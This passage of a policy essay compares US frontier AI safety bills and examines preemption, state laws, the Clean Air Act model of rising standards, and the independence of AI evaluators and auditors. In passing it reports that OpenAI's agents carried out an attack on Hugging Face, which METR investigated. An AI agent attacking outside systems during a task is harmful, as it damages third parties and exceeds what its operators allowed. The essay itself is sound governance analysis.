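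Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder to get a court order restricting a model. State courts can currently issue such orders under general laws, and California's attorney general is asking a state court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. Anthropic's draft would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't. Under the Act's wording, New York could apparently still enact the ban on dangerous releases that it dropped from the RAISE Act, because such a ban is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report incidents.

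At the federal level, however, the two bills are more alike than the criticism suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic's draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, too, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. Both bills would protect a company from an improvised order by a hostile administration, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. Hashim thought the dispute explained much of the draft, and that Anthropic, focused on protecting itself, had put its business interests first.

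Hashim also credited the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on companies' security and provisions addressing containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. These went beyond what any state law required. The draft's evaluation duty was less of an advance on Anthropic's own practice, since the company gave METR employees access similar to its own staff's in the same month.

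### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the text did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether labs can shut models down. The draft already preserved state laws on whistleblowers and children's safety, as well as state common law on liability.

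Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model because a government could abuse that power, but he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that governments must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters might be irreversible. He also thought that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for.

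Anthropic's draft let a court block a model only if the risk involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino said this threshold came directly from California law. But California uses those figures mainly to define which risks a company must plan for and disclose, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release. Anthropic had turned a threshold for planning and disclosure into one for emergency action. The FRONTIER Act does the same, so its stronger blocking power would also be unavailable for a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

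Chen objected that no publicly disclosed AI incident has reached this threshold. That matters less for blocking a model than for incident reporting, because a court or agency deciding whether to block a model would consider the harm it might cause, and a near miss could be evidence of a much larger risk. Proving that such a risk was imminent would still be difficult.

Anthropic's position has kept changing. On December 7 Amodei wrote that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that translates his post. He said Anthropic would support compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI systems to build their successors. He wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a floor. Others may not follow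 Anthropic's lead, though. A week earlier, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside the company.

### How preemption turns a floor into a ceiling

A federal minimum doesn't limit anyone by itself. It becomes a ceiling when Congress combines it with preemption:

1. Congress requires developers to do something, such as have an outside evaluation every six months.
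2. The same law bars states from imposing their own duties on that subject.
3. A state that wants evaluations every four months can't require them, so the federal minimum is now also the most that any state may ask for.
4. If a federal agency can update the rule, it can still raise the requirement as models become more dangerous.
5. If no agency can, the requirement stays where it is until Congress passes another law.

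The four-month figure comes from a Massachusetts bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other technology companies over the bill. Yet Anthropic's own draft federal bill would have overridden state rules of this kind.

Companies could still do more than the law required. But the sponsor of a state bill could no longer turn voluntary practices into requirements, even if every lab already had an evaluation every four months. Preemption would also end experiments like the Illinois audit. New York's new office would lose its power to demand more disclosure about catastrophic risk.

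The two federal bills differ on step 4. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them at least once a year and write the rules for licensing evaluators. Anthropic's draft had no such mechanism. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, as saying that a law that displaces state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim found the omission indefensible because Anthropic expects AI to advance so quickly.

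The thresholds that determine which companies the FRONTIER Act covers can move only in the wrong direction, however, because the under secretary may raise them but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the agency could not extend the law to that company, and states could not regulate it on the three preempted subjects. Anthropic's June framework sets its threshold ten times lower and suggests that legislators might eventually use models' capabilities instead of computing power.

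Under the FRONTIER Act, states could help enforce the federal standard but could not raise it. Their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law, and could keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers.

### The case for a single national standard

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers should not have to follow fifty state versions of the same rule. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office when the sponsors introduced the bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan also gave uniformity as a reason for the earlier draft. They argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

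Cimino pointed to precedents in nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal law already limits what states can do because Congress wanted one expert regulator. He also argued that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI safety law that doesn't constrain regulation. On this view, getting a federal law requires accepting preemption, and the question is whether the law is worth it.

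The country could be safer if Congress gave a capable agency powers that no state has used, even if states lost some of their own. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a dangerous model, but the FRONTIER Act would. A state might also lack the expertise and classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

A national minimum would reduce much of the variation between state laws without preemption, which weakens the argument that preemption is needed for uniformity. States would have less reason to pass their own laws if the federal one was good enough, and the three existing laws already share most of their definitions. Preemption is most valuable to companies when a state wants stricter rules than the federal ones. The comparison with nuclear regulation also counts against Anthropic's October draft, because nuclear regulators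 can license plants and update their rules, while the draft did not let Commerce license AI models or evaluators or update the rules for them.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. It already preferred federal rules in 2025, but the federal safety agreements it wanted California to accept then were voluntary. A company might want compulsory rules because it thinks the danger is growing, or because one law costs less to follow than several. A better test of OpenAI's motives would be whether it supported a national law that left states free to require more.

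### Do such rules protect the companies that propose them?

Critics often object that large labs favor duties they can already afford because the same duties would burden smaller rivals. 陈 argues that under Anthropic's draft, established companies could adapt most cheaply, while newcomers would have to pay a great deal to enter the market. The strength of this objection depends on which companies the rules cover.

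| Law or proposal | Computing power used in training | Financial test for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
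| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

An ordinary startup falls far below all of these. 陈 names only five companies likely to meet the thresholds in Anthropic's framework: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The objection therefore doesn't hold for the thousands of small companies that opponents of earlier bills said they were defending.

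The concern that labs will write rules to keep competitors out has more force for a well-funded challenger. Suppose a new lab spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has almost no revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it immediately because high spending alone is enough. SB 53's main duties would not apply to it, and the FRONTIER Act's would not apply until the lab's revenue passed $50 million over three years. But a lab that spent $350 million and earned $20 million a year would fall outside Anthropic's rules and still count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's thresholds are therefore harder on some challengers and easier on others, which one would not expect if Anthropic had designed them to keep competitors out.

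Compliance would also cost small covered companies proportionally more. If it cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it and a company with $10 billion would spend 0.1%. This gives the larger company an advantage, but compliance costs are probably a small obstacle next to the cost of chips. The FRONTIER Act reduces that advantage by reserving its most demanding evaluations for the largest developers, which is one reason its supporters say it leaves smaller firms free to build.

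A different version of the objection is that large labs will write rules that protect them from governments, and revenue thresholds don't address it. The most self-serving parts of the October draft would have spared Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from stricter state audits, agency standards that could rise over time, and a Commerce Department that could act without first winning in court. These parts had nothing to do with startups. A company that proposes such a law may gain no advantage over its competitors, because every large developer gets the same protection.

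## How can a floor taken from current practice be made to rise?

Legislators and judges in other fields have also had to decide how much weight to give an industry's existing practices. In a 1932 case about tugboats, an American court refused to let the industry's usual practices settle what the law required. In the Clean Air Act, Congress based its minimum standards on the cleanest existing plants and told a regulator to set stricter ones where it could.

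### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each lost the last of its three barges. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the masters of four other tows had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast predicted worse weather, but neither master heard it because their radios were broken. The masters had supplied the radios themselves, and the tugs' owner didn't check that they worked.

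In the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company on their coast supplied them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that an industry can't set its own test and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He thought radios were required because they were cheap and fairly reliable, and could alert a master to dangers he could learn about in no other way.

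Hand also had a narrower reason, which may be more useful for AI. The industry had no settled custom, since only some tugs had radios. Hand wrote that when some owners had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". On this reasoning, one careful company's precaution can become evidence against its competitors. If one AI lab cuts its agents off from the internet during hacking tests and another doesn't, a court could ask why the second didn't. SB 53 leaves room for such lawsuits because it preserves rights under other laws.

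Courts can therefore raise a standard without waiting for legislators or the rest of the industry. But they normally do so after someone has suffered a loss, and companies learn what the standard was only when a judge applies it to them. That may be tolerable when the loss is a coal barge, but it is a poor way to establish what precautions a lab should have taken against a pandemic.

### How the Clean Air Act uses the best plants

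Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury and benzene, originally required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits according to the risk to health. In twenty years the agency set them for only seven pollutants. In 1990 Congress told it to start from what the best plants were already achieving.

The formula is in section 112(d) of the Clean Air Act. For a new plant, the standard must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. For existing plants, it must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. The EPA can't use the expense of compliance as a reason to set a weaker standard.

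The EPA must go beyond this minimum if it considers a greater reduction achievable, taking into account cost, energy use and other effects, and it may ban emissions entirely. It must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it as necessary to reflect new practices and technology. Section 112(f) separately requires the EPA to tighten a standard within eight years of setting it if the remaining risk leaves public health without "an ample margin of safety".

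Section 111 covers new sources of other kinds of air pollution. When the EPA revises a standard under this section, it must consider any emission cuts beyond the legal requirement that plants have "achieved in practice", according to the official text on GovInfo. A company that exceeds the minimum therefore gives the regulator a reason to raise it for everyone.

Like the sponsors of frontier AI bills, Congress used existing practice here to show what was feasible. But it also specified whose practice counted and gave an agency the power and the duty to require more, neither of which California's legislators did in SB 53.

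### Whose practice counts?

The floor depends heavily on which companies it is based on. Suppose an inspector scores five labs from 0 to 10 on how well they test models for dangerous capabilities, and they get 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. A legislator who wants to codify "existing practice" could set the floor at any of these scores.

| Floor based on | Required score | Labs that must improve | Total improvement required |
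|---|---|---|---|
| The best lab | 9 | Four | 20 points |
| The average of the best three | 7 | Three | 12 points |
| The average of all five | 5 | Two | 6 points |
| What every lab already does | 1 | None | 0 points |

A sponsor could honestly call any of these rows existing practice, but their effects would range from transforming most of the industry (the first row) to changing nothing (the last). A floor based on what every lab does also lets the least careful lab decide what the law requires of the others.

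The choice matters in any industry, but it matters more in one with few companies, where a single company can lower the legal standard by changing its own policy. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies. If the best of the five labs cuts back its testing and falls from 9 to 4, a floor based on the best lab drops from 9 to 7, and one based on the average drops from 5 to 4. In an industry of thirty companies with the same spread of scores, six would have scored 9, so if one of them fell to 4, the best score would stay at 9 and the average would fall only to about 4.8.

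Even the Clean Air Act's formula gives odd results with so few companies. In an industry of thirty where the best 12% all score 9, the minimum for existing companies is 9. But when there are only five companies, the "best five" are the whole industry, and the minimum drops to 5. The rule for new plants would still require a 9 because it is based only on the best performer. A legislator borrowing the formula for AI would have to replace the best five with something like the best one or two.

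The legal definition of a frontier developer also affects the standard. If the lab that scores 1 earns too little revenue for the law to cover it, the average of the remaining four is 6. The revenue threshold, which legislators adopted to protect small companies, would then raise the standard for large ones.

A floor based on an average can rise without anyone inventing a better practice, as long as someone recalculates it:

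1. The law sets the floor at 5, and the two weakest labs improve to reach it. The labs now score 9, 7, 5, 5 and 5.
2. The new average is 6.2, so the next review raises the floor to 6.2.
3. Three labs improve again, and the following reviews raise the floor to about 6.9 and then 7.4.
4. The floor keeps approaching 9 but can't pass it unless the best lab improves.

This works only if the leading labs keep doing more than the law requires. If the two best labs cut back to 5 after the first step, every lab scores 5 and the floor never moves again. They might do so to save money or to avoid raising their own future obligations. The Clean Air Act doesn't rely entirely on this process, since the EPA can require more than the best plant achieves. Courts have held that the agency doesn't have to recalculate the original minimum at each review.

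The real labs' scores are similarly spread out. When Stelling and colleagues graded companies' frameworks, the best score was more than four times the worst. But those scores are judgments about documents, while instruments measure every plant's emissions in the same units. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law, found that the proposal's most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A regulator would need better methods before it could calculate an AI safety floor the way the EPA does. Until then, it could compare practices that are easy to observe, such as whether a lab uses an outside evaluator and how much time the evaluator gets.

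### Who writes the stricter standard?

AI laws and proposals already contain several mechanisms that might raise the floor. The main difference is that some allow someone other than the company to write a stricter standard, while others only require the company to keep its own document up to date.

| Device | Who writes the safety standard? | Can it become stricter without another statute? |
|---|---|---|
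| "State of the art" wording in the EU code | The company, but the European Commission can challenge it | Yes |
| Yearly review of definitions under SB 53 | The company | No |
| Agency rulemaking, as in the FRONTIER Act | The agency sets minimum requirements for the company's framework | Yes |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 in California | The company, while the state sets requirements for evaluators | Only for evaluators |
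| Licensing or random assignment of evaluators | Whoever writes the test that the evaluator applies | Only if someone can revise that test |

#### "State of the art" in the EU

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to keep their safety frameworks at least at the state of the art. The code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which is more demanding than the best practices companies have already accepted. So when someone develops a better test for dangerous capabilities, the obligation can rise without a change to the code's wording.

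SB 53 uses a weaker reference point. A company must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and can presumably say that it incorporates few of them. A consensus practice, which the whole industry accepts, is also likely to be closer to the 1 in the example than to the 9, whereas the state of the art should be close to 9 or above it.

But a signatory of the EU code still writes its own framework and is the first to decide what counts as the state of the art. Companies will disagree in good faith about whether a new method is ready to use, and a cautious lawyer can usually find an expert who thinks it isn't. The wording will matter only if the Commission has staff who know the research well enough to say that a company has fallen behind. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies in August 2026, so this is still largely untested. Signing is also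 voluntary, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act still applies to Meta, though, and requires companies to use testing methods that reflect the state of the art.

#### The yearly review in SB 53

Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The aim is to keep the law focused on the most advanced models as technology changes. For instance, if companies learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department can recommend a lower threshold.

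This review considers which companies the law covers, but not what those companies have to do. It leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which let OpenAI avoid reporting its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the ten subjects that a framework must address. The department could recommend covering twice as many companies, but each would still choose its own danger thresholds. The department can only make recommendations, so legislators would have to pass another bill to change anything.

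Large companies also have to review their frameworks every year, but they can meet this duty by rereading the document and deciding that nothing needs to change.

#### Agency rulemaking

An agency with the power to make rules can set the standard instead of leaving it to the company. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the Clean Air Act here, because an official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and regularly review them. New York's new office has a narrower power to require more reporting and publication. It could find out that a company's safeguards are weak, but probably couldn't order the company to strengthen them.

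ARI's (2026) blueprint for a federal law includes two features that could help keep its safety standards from becoming a permanent ceiling. A developer that met the federal standard would also satisfy any state requirement that was equivalent or less demanding, but states could still require more. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, a developer could ignore a state's 15-day deadline but would have to meet a 24-hour one. The whole law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to revisit the law, but if Congress couldn't agree, there would be no federal floor.

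Rulemaking depends on a competent, fair and reasonably fast agency. Eight years between reviews would be far too long for AI. Third Way's *Check before launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting of frontier models, warns that officials might judge a company by its relationship with the president. It notes that the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 but treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, very differently. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing what Anthropic had changed. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so Third Way asked whether the administration was predisposed to punish it.

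This objection is serious if officials decide case by case, but less so if they write general rules. A published rule applies to every company, officials have to give reasons for it, and companies can challenge it in court. Congress could also limit an agency's discretion with a provision like section 112(d), which would let the agency raise the standard above the best existing practice but never set it below the practice of a fixed reference group.

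### California's two laws on evaluators

An evaluator who can tell a company that its safety work is inadequate might raise standards even if the law doesn't set any. Two California bills on evaluators became law on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the first law, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system and explain their methods. The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization or ending its designation, and regularly review its criteria as technology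 and best practices change. Designated organizations must report their methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature every year.

These provisions let the state raise the standard for evaluators without another statute, but the law expressly doesn't require any company to hire a designated organization or undergo an audit in order to develop or release a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

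Under earlier versions of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state commission would have set a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard" against which evaluators could assess models. The second could have given California a published standard above the legal minimum, which a later legislature could make compulsory. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help it identify standards. These groups may produce good standards, but the companies will have a say in them, and nobody will be liable merely for failing to meet one.

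The law does give companies one reason to get an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Hand treated the tugboat industry's customs the same way, as useful evidence that couldn't settle the matter. Meeting the standard can help a company in court, but a judge can still decide that the standard was too low.

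AB 1405 works more like a business register. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public list of auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. People can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the list and refer the case to the attorney general. It can also adopt regulations to implement the law.

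Legislators weakened the law's rules on auditor independence as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose financial or other ties would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, but an auditor could apparently still start negotiating for a job with the company right after finishing a favorable audit.

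Neither law requires a frontier developer to improve its safety practices, and SB 53 doesn't require audits. For now, California is preparing a supply of auditors for duties that exist elsewhere, such as the Illinois audit requirement, or that a later legislature might add.

### Keeping evaluators independent

Under SB 813, a company may pay the evaluator it chooses as long as the payment is at a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result. This rules out obvious bribes, but a lab can still choose a lenient evaluator. If four of the five available evaluators would reject a lab's weak safety framework, the lab will look for the fifth. The other four will notice that they lost a client by being strict, and some of them may become more lenient.

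Licensing helps if the government takes licenses away from evaluators who are too lenient. Identifying them is difficult if nobody else has examined the same model, but the yearly reports under SB 813 might show that one organization uses much weaker methods than the others.

Random assignment deals with the problem more directly. If a public body picked one of the five evaluators at random, the lab in the example would have only a one in five chance of getting the lenient one. The evaluator would also have less reason to please the lab, since a favorable review wouldn't bring repeat business.

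There is good evidence that this can work in another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone would have achieved.

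Assigning evaluators would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, because very few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models and most of them already work with the labs. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* notes that METR receives computing credits from labs it works with. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that McNerney's office republished, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. None of this shows that METR went easy on anyone, but an evaluator that needs $400,000 of a company's product to investigate that company can't work without its cooperation. A rule that excluded every evaluator with such ties might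 leave nobody to assign.

A public fund could pay for credits, and a law could require labs to give assigned evaluators access. Both measures would reduce this dependence even while evaluators remained few. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors were staying independent of the AI industry. These reports would alert Congress to a loss of independence but would not correct it.

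Governments could also do the evaluations themselves. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that they should at first, because a healthy private market for evaluations doesn't exist yet. As the market developed, the government could hand the work to approved private evaluators, but it would always keep the power to act itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier labs. With so few labs, one competent team could examine them all by the same method.

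The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues instead that the government can't simply run established tests, because nobody yet knows when a lab has tested a model enough to call it safe. It proposes that private evaluators develop the science quickly while the government licenses them and sets the standard. Tech Policy Press also doubts that a federal testing center would be independent, and writes that the current one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, isn't free of industry influence.

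ARI's order seems better for checking labs against existing tests, while private groups may well be better at inventing new ones. A law could use both, but government evaluators would need a proper budget. According to LawAI, the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for the center and put it in charge of the private evaluators. That is a lot for a testing center but little compared with what the labs spend on the models it would examine.

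If evaluators only check whether a company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, the company can pass by promising little, even if the evaluators are fully independent. Evaluators can raise the floor when the law requires them to judge whether the framework is good enough, and when someone other than the company has to act on their judgment.

### The SAFE AI Act

Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, outlined another federal bill on November 19, 2026: the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require frontier labs to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would add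 civil penalties, outside checks and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Targeted News Service reports that the sponsors published a discussion draft on December 2.

Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. States could still pass stricter rules, as Illinois did when it required audits after California and New York had passed laws without that requirement. If a stricter rule worked, other states or Congress could copy it.

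Jacobs also said the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes", so that Americans' safety would never depend on a company's promise. Requiring labs to update their frameworks would make the law adapt, but safety would still depend on the companies' promises. To meet both aims, the bill needs to let an agency set requirements that a company can't avoid by the way it writes its framework.

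### The White House Accord

The federal government is also pursuing a voluntary route. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

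The Accord now has deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have also set January dates for board reviews.

A company can leave a voluntary agreement or fall short of it without paying a fine, so this "minimum" is not a legal floor. If the companies draft the standards, they are once again updating their own text. If the government drafts them and keeps the power to revise them, the Accord will have taken over some of the drafting, but there will still be no way to enforce the result. A company that publicly claimed to meet the standards but didn't could be in trouble under consumer protection law, as OpenAI may be over its statements about its test environments.

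Choosing the auditors raises the same problem as in California. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one despite her commercial interest, because an audit by a firm that the lab selected, against standards that the lab helped to write, could tell the public very little.

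Even a weak Accord could affect what legislators can demand. When California considered compulsory audits in 2025, Scott Wiener couldn't say that labs already had them. If the six companies keep to their timetable, a bill's sponsor in 2027 will be able to say that all six do, including Meta and xAI's owner, which have lagged on safety. Opponents would probably reply that the law should require only the kind of audit the companies had already chosen. A state sponsor would also need the power to require audits. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring outside audits for catastrophic risk, while the SAFE AI Act, as its sponsors describe it, would allow such requirements.
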